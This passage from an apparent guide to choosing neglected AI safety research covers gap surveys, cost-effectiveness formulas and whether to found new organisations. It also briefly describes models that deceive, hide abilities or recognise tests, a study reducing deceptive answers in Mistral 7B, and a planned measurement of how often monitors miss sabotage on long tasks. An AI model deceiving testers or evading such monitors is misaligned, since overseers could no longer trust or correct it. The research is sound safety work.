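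The study probably undercounts existing work, since companies and governments have reason to keep security projects quiet. Gekker and colleagues asked around about private projects but acknowledge that they could not find them all. Irregular also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells red-teaming and audits, and the projects with the second and third highest cost-effectiveness scores were audit protocols and specifications for red-teaming. The paper discloses this interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. People who sell audits may know better than others what audits lack, but a newcomer could be more confident that a gap is real if someone without a commercial interest also identified it.

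The 2026 Singapore Consensus relies on agreement among a larger group. Its organisers began with the International AI Safety Report and earlier lists of research priorities, then revised the text using comments from more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, many of whom met in May. The contributors' three most urgent priorities were misuse, the safety of open-weight models that are nearly as capable as the best closed ones, and models that can undermine tests or oversight. They also devoted a separate section to society's ability to withstand AI incidents, because the number of incidents had kept growing despite efforts to prevent them.

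The organisers were looking for broad agreement, so this process is good at identifying widely recognised problems but less likely to find one that only a few people have noticed. They chose priorities in response to recent events and did not measure how many people were already working on each. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they left out policy research, so neither document could show a shortage of it.

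Michael Dickens, by contrast, relied mainly on his own judgement. The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned him to review AI safety and governance broadly and find neglected projects. He had three months and narrowed the task to two subjects: advocacy about the risk of human extinction from AI, and the effects of advanced AI on animals. He left out technical research because it had more money, several funders were already looking for neglected ideas there, and he felt poorly placed to judge technical ideas. These are sensible reasons for choosing a subject, but as a result he did not compare his recommendations with technical projects.

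Dickens writes in the report that he made no serious attempt to estimate the amount of work in research and in policy or advocacy. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, could give a different impression, because it describes a rapid landscape analysis covering 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations and puts funding for advocacy and other implementation work at less than 10% of funding for research. Dickens does cite an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that governance researchers outnumber advocates by three to one. That supports his view that advocacy is relatively small, but it doesn't show that the field needs more of it.

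Dickens considers whether people avoid advocacy because it could do harm. Some people he respects believe it backfires by default, for reasons he admits he doesn't understand. He counters that his earlier research found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. He infers that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, but acknowledges he has no direct evidence. Asking the people who believe advocacy backfires for their reasons would test this gap better than estimating its size again.

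Dickens's case for work on animals is more speculative. He argues that if there is a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals, the subject could deserve more money, because it receives much less than 20% of AI safety funding. The comparison works only if the possible harm is of similar importance and a dollar buys about as much progress in either field. Dickens thinks the subject is probably less important than preventing human extinction.

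### Which gaps recur

| Claimed gap | Who names it | How far it depends on a view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of systems, data or incident reports beyond the companies that hold them | O'Brien and colleagues; Strauss and colleagues; Gekker and colleagues; Singapore AI Safety Institute | Little, because it would help research on most risks |
| Monitoring and limiting AI agents | O'Brien and colleagues; Gekker and colleagues; Singapore AI Safety Institute | Little, because agents can do harm through error, misuse or aims of their own |
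| Protecting model weights | O'Brien and colleagues; Gekker and colleagues | Partly, because it matters most to people who fear theft by states |
| Tests for models that hide abilities or recognise a test | O'Brien and colleagues; Singapore AI Safety Institute | Partly, because it matters more if models are likely to mislead testers |
| Harm to users in everyday life | Strauss and colleagues; Singapore AI Safety Institute | Considerably, because some people give priority to catastrophes |
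| Advocacy and the drafting of AI laws | Dickens | Heavily, because he assumes a serious risk of extinction and little time |
| Effects of advanced AI on animals | Dickens | Heavily, because it rests on the moral importance of animals |

The most widely shared claim is about access to information, which is an obstacle to research, not a research topic. A newcomer can't remove that obstacle by starting another project, but someone who could negotiate data access for many groups might contribute more.

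These sources are not fully independent, so their agreement counts for less, as it does with replications that share people or data. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research co-wrote the security paper and commented on the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Strauss and colleagues reused part of the IAPS collection of company papers. The organisers in Singapore started from other people's lists of priorities.

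A problem's appearance on several lists is also better evidence that it matters than that it is neglected. Funders and founders read these lists, so the problem may soon stop being neglected. When a claim depends on a view of the risk, readers need to judge separately whether few people work on the problem and whether it should be a priority. Somebody who thinks human extinction from AI is very unlikely could accept Dickens's point that few people draft AI laws and still reject his priorities.

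### Choosing work because it is neglected

AE Studio, an American company, uses neglect as a main criterion for choosing its research. It has more than 160 programmers, designers and data scientists, and says its profitable consulting business lets it fund overlooked ideas. The Shallow Review's entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, estimates that about 15 full-time equivalents work on the programme. The team looks for promising ideas that others have missed, including ideas from theorists who need engineers, and builds prototypes to test them.

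AE Studio argues that nobody knows which ideas will solve alignment, yet talent and money go to a handful of popular agendas. Each neglected approach may have only a small chance of success, but many attempts together could have a good chance of producing at least one. That depends on each idea's chance of success, which nobody knows. If 15 people each pursued a separate idea with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 14%, assuming the ideas succeed or fail independently. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 1.5%. An idea's neglect is some evidence for the lower figure if experts have examined it and passed it over, but not if nobody has examined it.

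AE Studio had hoped that brain–computer interfaces would enhance human intelligence and so help people solve alignment. It says it dropped this approach because it came to think the technology was unlikely to develop quickly enough. Because AE Studio gave its reason, anyone who finds the same area empty can check whether the technology has since advanced.

One of the programme's main results concerns deception. To deceive someone, a model must represent what it believes differently from what it wants the other person to believe. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce that difference. They gave a model pairs of similar prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, and trained it to make its internal activations for the two more alike. In Mistral 7B, a small language model, the share of deceptive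 responses fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, with no observed loss of general ability.

The effect is large, but the test was narrow. The researchers adapted a text scenario from earlier work on deception and tested each of five trained versions on 250 examples. A model might learn to answer honestly in that kind of scenario and still deceive people in others. The method could also impair a model's ability to recognise that other people know different things, since this requires the model to distinguish itself from them. The result justifies further tests on larger models and more varied tasks, but it does not yet show that the field was wrong to neglect the idea.

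A later project shows how an approach can stop being neglected. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a training method that directs dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, into separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. A developer could then offer one version to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another to the public without training two models. Two of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, and AE Studio reports that ICML, a major machine learning conference, selected the paper as a spotlight. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

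The problem that GRAM addresses was never obviously neglected. The Singapore Consensus lists keeping dangerous knowledge out of models among its priorities, and companies were already filtering training data for that purpose. AE Studio and its partners added a method. AE Studio founded a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, which says it supports work that typical funding models neglect. Its funders include UK AISI and Anthropic, so some established funders now support these ideas too. That may be a success for the programme, but it also makes neglect a weaker reason for the next researcher to choose the same ideas.

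Another of the programme's criteria seems to conflict with its search for neglected ideas. Making a model safer often makes it less useful, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. AE Studio prefers methods with a negative tax, which improve safety and capability together, because companies would have a reason to keep using them. But companies would also have a reason to develop these methods themselves, so such a method is likely to stay neglected only if companies have overlooked it or doubt that it works. More capable systems may also create new dangers.

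These projects do not yet show whether neglect is a good criterion for choosing research. The Shallow Review lists three papers for the programme, and papers contain little about ideas that failed early. A fair test would need a list of every approach that AE Studio tried, what each cost, and why the studio continued or stopped it.

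## Estimating what a new agenda would add

A real gap is not necessarily the best place for five more researchers, because other gaps may be just as real and crowded areas usually have unsolved problems too. To compare these options, founders and funders need to estimate how much good the same amount of extra work would do in each. These estimates are rough, but making them shows which guesses the case for a new agenda depends on.

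### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The most widely used method comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, explained how GiveWell Labs, which later became Coefficient Giving, was choosing political causes to fund. He considered a cause's importance (how much good a victory would do), tractability (how likely a victory was) and crowdedness (how many others were already pushing for similar goals). He thought his team could judge each only coarsely. For example, it could sort causes by importance into enormous, reasonable and relatively minor, but with limited confidence. He therefore gave no formula, and looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and compared well with similar causes on the other two.

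A quantitative version followed in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice. It uses neglectedness in place of crowdedness and defines each factor as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

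Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, each 1% increase in effort would solve 0.1% of the problem, and 20 people work on it. One more person is a 5% increase, which solves 0.5% of the problem and does 5 units of good. If 200 people worked on it, the same person would do only half a unit. For research, the share solved can be a probability, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it.

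*Against neglectedness*, a forum essay, objects that the middle terms of the equation cancel, so anything could replace them. That is true, and the three factors are useful only if they are easier to estimate than the final answer, as they often are for research. Nobody can observe the good that one more interpretability researcher would do, but people can count the existing ones and ask specialists what twice as many could achieve.

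### Why later researchers add less

The usual next step is to assume that tractability and importance stay the same as an area grows. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* attributes this assumption to a talk by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on research priorities at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. If *R* is the effort in an area, *P* is progress and *T* is the constant tractability, a small increase in effort adds

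d*P* = *T* × d*R* ÷ *R*

Adding up all the small increases between *R*₁ and *R*₂ gives

*P*₂ − *P*₁ = *T* × ln(*R*₂ ÷ *R*₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Progress then depends on the ratio of new effort to old, so going from 5 people to 10 achieves as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

Suppose five researchers can join an area with 45 people or one with five. With *T* left out, the gains are

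- in the crowded area, ln(50 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.105
- in the small area, ln(10 ÷ 5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The second is about 6.6 times the first, so the five should join the crowded area only if a unit of progress there is at least 6.6 times as valuable, counting both the area's importance and tractability.

A simple model gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Suppose an area has ten problems that would each take one person a month, ten that would take ten months and ten that would take a hundred. If researchers solve the easiest first, the first ten take 10 months in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort therefore solves ten more problems. In his fuller version, Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery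 outweighs all the others. The last assumption may be false for AI alignment, where one reliable method could be worth more than everything else.

Some empirical evidence suggests that research has logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic. Approvals of new drugs in the United States followed the same pattern, though other causes may have contributed. How fast returns diminish depends on the measure of progress. A commenter on another forum post, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, pointed out that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors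 a year. AI safety has no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can check which of these patterns it follows.

The example also uses current staff as a stand-in for all past work, which is reasonable if the two areas have grown at similar rates. By Cotton-Barratt's formula for steady growth, an area of 45 people that has grown by 20% a year has about 270 person-years of work behind it. If it had grown by 50% a year, it would have only 135 person-years behind it and probably more easy problems left.

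### Subtracting displaced work

The calculation so far treats all five people as additions. Suppose that three of them are among the 45 already in the crowded area, and would have continued equivalent work there without the new agenda. The area then grows from 45 people to 47, and the gain falls to

ln(47 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.043

This is about two fifths of the first estimate. The answer hardly changes if the three are outsiders who were about to join the area anyway. The comparison is then between 50 people and 48, which gives 0.041.

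A funder who is deciding only whether to support the crowded agenda should use the corrected figure. Comparing that agenda with one in the small area requires correcting both options. If all five people go to the small area, the three experienced ones leave the crowded area, which shrinks from 45 people to 42 and loses ln(45 ÷ 42) ≈ 0.069 units of progress. With that loss included, the two options break even when progress in the crowded area is about 6.2 times as valuable per unit, only slightly less than before. Displacement greatly reduces what the new agenda adds in the crowded area, but it is not by itself a reason for the same five people to go elsewhere.

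The other two recruits may also be leaving useful work. If both come from a third area with ten researchers, that area loses ln(10 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.223. If progress in the two areas is equally valuable, the new agenda does harm overall, with a net effect of 0.043 − 0.223 = −0.18. The loss disappears if their former employer replaces them with equally good people from outside AI safety. Founders can check for this loss before hiring by asking each candidate what they would do otherwise and whether anyone would fill the position they leave.

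Money is harder to trace because a new agenda may change what funders do. Cotton-Barratt's models assume that other people's funding does not respond, which he expects to be roughly right in the short term. Later, a promising project might attract new money, or funders might decide the area has enough and move elsewhere. Coefficient Giving says its long commitments can help establish a neglected area and bring in other donors. A small group without a track record has less reason to expect this, and should leave such effects out of its estimate unless a particular donor has told it to expect them.

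### How much sooner the result arrives

Logarithmic returns suit a broad area with many problems. For a single result, the more natural question is often when somebody else would have produced it. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, argues that research left undone now usually happens later, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. If *R* people are working on a problem in the year they solve it, one extra person-year beforehand saves the last person-year of their effort, so the solution arrives 1/*R* years sooner, or about 18 days with 20 people.

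The year of the solution is unknown, so he averages over the possibilities. His version for quick estimates is

benefit per dollar ≈ *p* × *B* ÷ (*R*₀ × ln(*y* ÷ *z*))

Here *B* is the benefit of having the solution for a year, *R*₀ is current annual spending, *z* is total spending so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. In his example of nuclear fusion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, annual spending of $5 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times today's total give $22 of benefit per dollar. These inputs are guesses, and he thinks the model's assumptions usually add an error of no more than a factor of two or three.

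Hazel can use a simpler calculation because it plans one result for June 2027, with a 51% chance that nobody else will have published it by then. Suppose its founders also guess that in this case the figure would otherwise appear ten months later on average, and that Hazel has an 80% chance of finishing on time. The expected gain is then

0.51 × 0.80 × 10 ≈ 4 months

If Hazel employs three people for eight months to get the figure four months sooner, each month gained takes about six person-months of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what companies would do with the figure during those four months. If they would change nothing until the following year, the speed-up is worthless.

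Finishing first can also free other people's time. If Elm hears of Hazel's result early enough, it can drop its own work on the same measurement and start something else. Cotton-Barratt counts this as a separate benefit, and would discount it if others might use the freed resources less well (by a fifth, in his example). Hazel would lose this benefit if it kept its plans quiet until publication.

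The speed-up estimate works badly when a result has a deadline. Cotton-Barratt's example is breaking a cipher to read a single message. Similarly, a company that decides in July 2027 whether to rely on a monitor gains nothing from a figure that arrives in August. For that decision, Hazel raises the chance that a figure is public in time from 49% to about 90%. The founders should value this increase and not add the four-month speed-up to it, since both numbers describe the same contribution.

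### Objections to the estimates

Very small areas may have increasing returns. Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that early work may go into equipment and learning before it produces any benefit, so later contributions achieve more than the first, and gives solar power and meat substitutes as examples. Research groups may behave similarly. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, modelled interactions between scientists and concluded that small groups must strive to reach a critical mass. But the evidence for thresholds is disputed. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same model, reports that multiple citation analyses found no support for the traditional idea that research becomes acceptable only above a certain group size.

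80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas, and that the first people in an area learn whether the problem is solvable, which is valuable even if they solve nothing. This seems right for Hazel, whose first months will be spent building programming tasks. Those months are a reason to fund the project for long enough to use the tasks, but they don't make the area a bad choice.

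The logarithm may still exaggerate the advantage of small areas. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a scientific field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. If both areas in the earlier example followed the square-root pattern, the crowded one would need to be only about 2.6 times as valuable as the other. Most AI safety agendas are young, so a founder should try both formulas.

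Work on some problems yields almost no benefit until they are solved. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems" and says that designing a safe advanced AI is one if a small mistake would ruin the result. Every necessary hour of work on such a problem is equally valuable, however many people have already worked on it. The speed-up estimate suits these problems better because it treats the solution as arriving all at once.

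The numbers themselves are often poor. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a post about back-of-the-envelope estimates that use the three factors, warns of "conclusion-laundering", in which authors turn their existing opinions into figures that look like independent evidence. Even the staff count, which seems the firmest input, can be very uncertain. For chain-of-thought monitoring, Arb Research's guess runs from 10 to 100 full-time equivalents. Adding five people yields a gain of 0.405 at the lower end, more than eight times the 0.049 at the upper end. Using the midpoint understates the expected gain. If 10 and 100 are equally likely, the average gain is 0.227, but the gain calculated for 55 people is only 0.087. It is better to calculate the gain for each plausible staff count and average the results.

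The way a problem is defined can also bias the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. For example, hardly anyone measures monitors on tasks longer than eight hours, while dozens of people study monitoring. If Hazel counts only the people doing that measurement, it must also count only the value of the measurement, not the value of solving monitoring. Hazel could also count the same fact twice. Karnofsky noted that nobody can judge tractability fully apart from crowdedness, since a newcomer has more chance of making a difference where existing efforts leave gaps. An expert who calls an area tractable because few people work on it has already included its neglectedness.

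80,000 Hours treats a hundredfold difference between two problems as reasonably reliable, and anything below about thirtyfold as a close call. By that standard, the factor of 6.6 is a close call. The standard is probably too strict for two agendas within AI safety, because they share many uncertainties, including the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. But a difference in tractability alone can easily outweigh a difference in staff. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates that tractability varies by two to three orders of magnitude among problems that people bother to analyse. Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems that are plausibly solvable but of unknown difficulty gives a narrower spread, because the amount of work remaining appears inside a logarithm. Raising *y* ÷ *z* from 10 to 1,000 only divides the result by three.

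A more basic objection is that neglect may be a sign of low value. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes an extreme case in which all funders have the same values and good information. They move money to wherever it does the most good at the margin, until extra money would do equal good in every funded cause. In the example, this would mean that 45 people work in one area and five in the other because progress in the first is nine times as valuable. Since nine is more than 6.6, the new team should join the crowded area. Oehlsen (2024) describes how Coefficient Giving tried to equalise marginal returns in its global health and wellbeing work, so at least one large funder aims at something like this.

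AI safety researchers are unlikely to have spread themselves so well, because specialists disagree about priorities and people also choose agendas for the mentors, jobs or publications they offer. Still, according to *Neglectedness is not enough*, neglect is informative only if it has a cause unrelated to the problem's relevance and tractability, for example that the problem is new rather than difficult. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the area for bad reasons. A founder who can't name such a reason should give the small staff count little weight.

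### Six criteria

Because the estimates are so uncertain, a decision should also rest on evidence that people can check more directly. The following criteria cover the main ways a new agenda can add nothing.

| Criterion | Evidence that meets it | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The result matters | A sceptical specialist accepts the chain of steps from the result to lower risk | Nobody can name a decision or later project that the result would change |
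| Others will not produce it in time | A dated forecast uses replies from the closest groups | A funded team plans to give the same users the same result by the same date |
| Its assumptions differ from those of existing work | The new work does not need some doubtful assumption that its neighbours share | One discovery would defeat the new agenda and its neighbours together |
| The team has access or skill that others lack | It has a signed access agreement, a working pilot or a record of similar work | The neighbours could do the work just as well with what they have |
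| A named user would act on the result | The user has written down what they would do if the figure were high or low | The user is interested but would act the same way whatever the figure |
| A stated finding would end the project | The team and its funder have agreed on a threshold and a date | The team would treat any finding as a reason to continue |

Averaging across the six criteria would hide serious failures. An unimportant result is not worth having, however skilled the team is. A project that fails the second criterion may still be useful as a check if it meets the third, but one that fails both is probably redundant. Failing the third alone matters less if the shared assumption is very likely to be true. For theoretical work, the named user may be another research group that would start a different project after seeing the result.

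The fourth criterion can outweigh a large difference in crowdedness. *Against neglectedness* argues that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so the match between person and problem matters more than how many others work on it. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already allows for personal fit to make up to a hundredfold difference. Both views imply that an exceptional interpretability researcher should not switch subjects just because fewer people work on another one. Founders should be wary of applying this argument to themselves, and should ask former colleagues or a funder to judge their fit.

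Which skills or access are scarce also depends on what the area lacks. Feng notes that a well-funded area may have too few people with the right skills, so that another specialist would achieve a great deal while another million dollars would achieve little. A comment under *Against neglectedness* suggests measuring effective effort as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. On that formula, if funding grows fourfold and the number of skilled people stays the same, one more skilled person adds twice as much as before, which a staff count alone would not show.

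Hazel meets some of the criteria better than others. Its forecast gives it a fair chance of publishing first. It wants to serve companies that rely on monitors but has not yet named one. To meet the fifth criterion, Hazel could ask one such company at what miss rate the company would return to having people review long tasks. If the company already reviews every long task, or would keep its monitor at any plausible miss rate, knowing the miss rate would not help it.

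The third criterion is a bigger problem. Hazel, Elm and Fir all assume that a model told to sabotage its task behaves like one that decides to do so on its own. If it doesn't, all three figures could mislead their users in the same way, even if Hazel writes its own software and builds its own tasks. The founders could set aside part of the budget to test whether the miss rate changes when the model has a reason to sabotage its task but hasn't been told to.

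Hazel also has no special access, since it plans to use models that anyone can download. Its case depends on whether it can build realistic tasks that take a skilled person more than eight hours, which Elm has not yet done. A pilot of ten finished tasks would be better evidence of this than the founders' qualifications. If monitors miss sabotage about as often in those tasks as in short ones, Elm's existing figure is probably good enough for companies, which would be a reason to end the project. Ten tasks can reveal only a large difference, so the founders should decide in advance how large a difference would justify continuing.

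### What to measure after a year

The best available test of whether an agenda added anything is to compare events with the forecast the founders wrote down at the start. Counting publications would not show this, because a redundant paper counts as much as an original one. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to estimate the returns to research, describes many difficulties in choosing measures even where researchers can use patents or economic productivity, and AI safety has no equivalent of either.

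The estimate should start with when others reached the same result. If Elm publishes its own figure three months after Hazel, Hazel gained about three months, not the ten its founders assumed. But Elm might have slowed down after seeing Hazel's paper, so Hazel should ask for Elm's schedule at the beginning and later compare the planned publication date with the actual one. If nobody else has published after a year, the gain is still unknown, because it may be large or nobody else may have wanted the figure.

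How the user acts on a result is better evidence than their opinion of it. A company that promised to review long tasks by hand if the miss rate exceeded a certain level should be able to show the new rule or explain why it did not adopt one. Praise and citations are weaker signs because they don't require the user to change anything. For a theoretical agenda, the founders can look for a project that another group started, changed or abandoned because of the result.

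Displacement becomes easier to estimate once people have moved. The founders can check whether their staff's former employers refilled the vacated positions, then repeat the logarithmic calculation with the actual numbers. A funder can also follow up the proposals it narrowly rejected. If most of those teams found money elsewhere and produced similar results, the funder's own grants probably changed less than it thought. A few cases are weak evidence, and the rejected proposals may have been weaker from the start, but the comparison would cost most funders little.

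The original estimate may also be out of date. Coefficient Giving reports that it periodically reviews each of its funds because a promising cause can become crowded, and that it may then expand a programme, make it independent or close it. A research group can review its own agenda in the same way. If several new teams have started to measure monitors on long tasks, Hazel's founders should recalculate what they would add before they plan a second year.

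## Choosing between a new organisation and an existing one

Evidence that work is worth doing does not show that it needs a new organisation. Hazel's case rests on a missing figure, which an existing university group or nonprofit could publish just as well. People easily confuse the two claims because whoever notices a gap often wants to lead the group that fills it. A funder can separate them by asking whether the work would still be worth funding if somebody else did it.

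### Five ways to get the work done

The table compares five options. The entries describe what usually happens, and individual groups differ.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Access to models | Freedom to publish | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join an existing group | One salary and some of a manager's time | Fast after hiring, but the group sets the priorities | Whatever the group has | The group decides | The researcher moves to another project |
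| Start a team inside one | Several salaries and the leaders' support | Fast if the leaders agree, since payroll and offices exist | At a company, perhaps unreleased models | The host decides, and a company may refuse | The host moves the staff elsewhere |
| Collaborate across groups | Salaries, plus time spent agreeing who does what | As fast as the slowest partner | Partners may pool access if their contracts allow it | Partners need to settle this before they start | Each partner returns to its own work |
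| Replicate for a fixed period | A few salaries for some months | Fast, because the method exists | Often public models are enough | High, if the funder accepts any result | The team disbands |
| Found an organisation | Salaries, administration and the founders' time | Slow at first | Only what it can download or negotiate | Highest, apart from conditions on access or grants | Staff lose their jobs |

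Starting an organisation does not have to cost much at first. *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, from Catalyze Impact, an incubator that helps founders start new organisations, suggests that $50,000 to $300,000 can launch a nonprofit. But founders spend months on hiring, accounts and fundraising that they could have spent on research. A fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives a project's grants and handles its administration, can take over some of this work. *Founder Toolkit* (2026), from AISafety.com, lists several, including one that gives projects a temporary home while they test their ideas. Timaeus had a fiscal sponsor when it began.

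A team can also get funding to study a single question without founding an organisation. Business Today reports that grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and may come with computing power and expert advice.

A team inside a company may get the best access to models, but the company can close it. OpenAI created a mission alignment team in 2024 to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader "chief futurist". A company can do the same to a research team, although research was not this team's main work. The employees kept their jobs, whereas people at an independent group would probably lose theirs if it closed.

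Some projects begin inside an existing organisation and leave later. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) took this approach with its support for university AI safety groups. It planned to turn the work into an independent or fiscally sponsored project within four months, and recruited a co-founder who had helped to plan the move. It made the second co-founder's longer-term post conditional on funding. CEA therefore paid for some of the early work before anyone had to commit to a permanent organisation.

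Hazel needs three people for eight months to produce one figure, which is too little work to justify a new organisation. Joining Fir would give Hazel access to an unreleased model, but it would probably lose the right to publish. Joining Elm would save time but leave nobody to check Elm's figure. The best choice is probably a temporary team at another nonprofit, with a written right to publish. If the figure matters and raises enough questions for several more years of work, the founders can reconsider starting a new organisation.

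### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

*There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023) is the best-known argument for founding a new organisation. Hobbhahn had just started Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims, and he warned that his piece was "certainly biased". He accepted that it is normally smarter to join an existing organisation, learn from its staff and help it grow, but he thought AI safety was an exception for four reasons.

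He argued first that the field was wasting talent. He guessed that 2 to 20 times as many capable people wanted to work in AI safety as there were places for them. The lower figure roughly covers people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one those who could do so within six months with a decent mentor. He said he had no solid method and relied on Apollo's own applications, the people whom training programmes and other employers had rejected, and conversations with recruiters. These sources can make the surplus look larger than it is, because someone rejected by ten places may be counted ten times.

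Hobbhahn also thought that new organisations would take very little away from the rest of the field, even if more than half of them failed. Many of their staff would otherwise do no safety work, and some might join teams that make AI more capable. If a group closed, its members could take their new skills to another.

Hobbhahn's third claim was that existing groups grow too slowly. He compared alignment, which then had perhaps 100 to 500 full-time workers, with the Manhattan Project's 130,000 and the Apollo programme's 400,000. If alignment is about as hard, the field would need to grow roughly a thousandfold. He expected advanced AI sooner than many people did, so he wanted tenfold growth every two years and doubted that existing groups could manage it alone. He called this part of the argument fairly speculative. The comparison is weak because both projects employed huge numbers of people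 in construction and manufacturing, which alignment research may not require.

Finally, he argued that a founder can begin without a great agenda. A new team could spend about a year replicating or extending other people's work, or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over, and would develop its own ideas along the way. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a full group. He also recommended that two to five people try working together for six months and disband if it went badly.

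This last claim matters most for redundancy because it is a recommendation to repeat existing work as training. Repeating a study can also help others, but a team that wants practice will tend to choose one that is easy to copy. A funder could ask the team to practise instead on a doubtful result that somebody depends on.

### Replies to Hobbhahn

Ajeya Cotra, then the senior programme officer for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that the funder wanted to spend more and would be excited to support some new organisations. But she was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, and she had no staff. She added that seed money for new organisations, particularly ones with young and inexperienced founders, often led to complications that academic grants did not. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to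 start an organisation than for paying the same person to study or change careers. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, also expected to prioritise independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations.

Cotra's reply concerned whether founders could get money. Another objection is that founders tend to pick subjects that already have jobs, mentors and recognised skills, because those are the subjects they know. Incubators may therefore produce more groups in crowded areas, and advice to begin by extending an existing agenda makes this more likely. Funders can add to the problem by asking for a clear plan within a few months, since a familiar agenda is easier to explain.

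A new organisation could also spend its first months studying the problem in search of a new approach, a possibility missing from Hobbhahn's choice between having a great agenda and extending someone else's. Six months of funding discourages this, because a group that explores a risky idea and finds nothing may have to close. Exploration would be more reasonable if the people involved had two years of secure income, even if the organisation's own grant were shorter.

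The alternative to founding a new organisation is for existing groups to hire more people. They already have managers and administrators, and their researchers can work together. A commenter named Wache once opposed new organisations for these reasons, but changed his mind after asking people at existing groups why they did not expand. He concluded that growth is harder than it looks, because a larger group is harder to manage, takes longer to change direction, and still needs more administration. Its projects also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can harm the others.

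Another commenter wanted new teams to work under the full control of established organisations, arguing that every independent group is one more place where dangerous information could leak or somebody could go ahead with a project that others consider harmful. This is a good argument for putting a team that handles pathogen data inside a host with strong security, but it is much weaker for a group like Hazel, which can start work without secret information.

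### Money and hiring in 2026

Hobbhahn's claims depended on conditions in 2023, and some of those have changed. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and $351 million in 2025. The funder committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. It has also shortened its investigations, and most grants now need active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. Staff time still limits the funder, as it did in 2023, but it now sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job.

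Future money is less certain. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), this also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. Stan reports that the next wave of philanthropic money depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. A founder should not hire people in expectation of money from either source until a funder has made a definite promise.

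There still seems to be a surplus of junior researchers. After about 30 conversations with senior leaders, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, reported in spring 2026 that advertisements for research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants. The field's roughly 20 research fellowships expect to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows this year, about twice the number of staff that McAleese counted at safety organisations in 2025. The number of individual people is smaller because many do several programmes in a row.

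However, applicant numbers are weak evidence of quality. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) points out that MATS, the training programme he helps to run, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. A critic replied that the rate would also fall if more people applied who had learned what selectors look for. Kidd cited better technical scores and mentor ratings as evidence that participants had improved, while the critic thought that many now understood less about why AI might be dangerous. They may both be right, since participants can improve technically while understanding the risk less.

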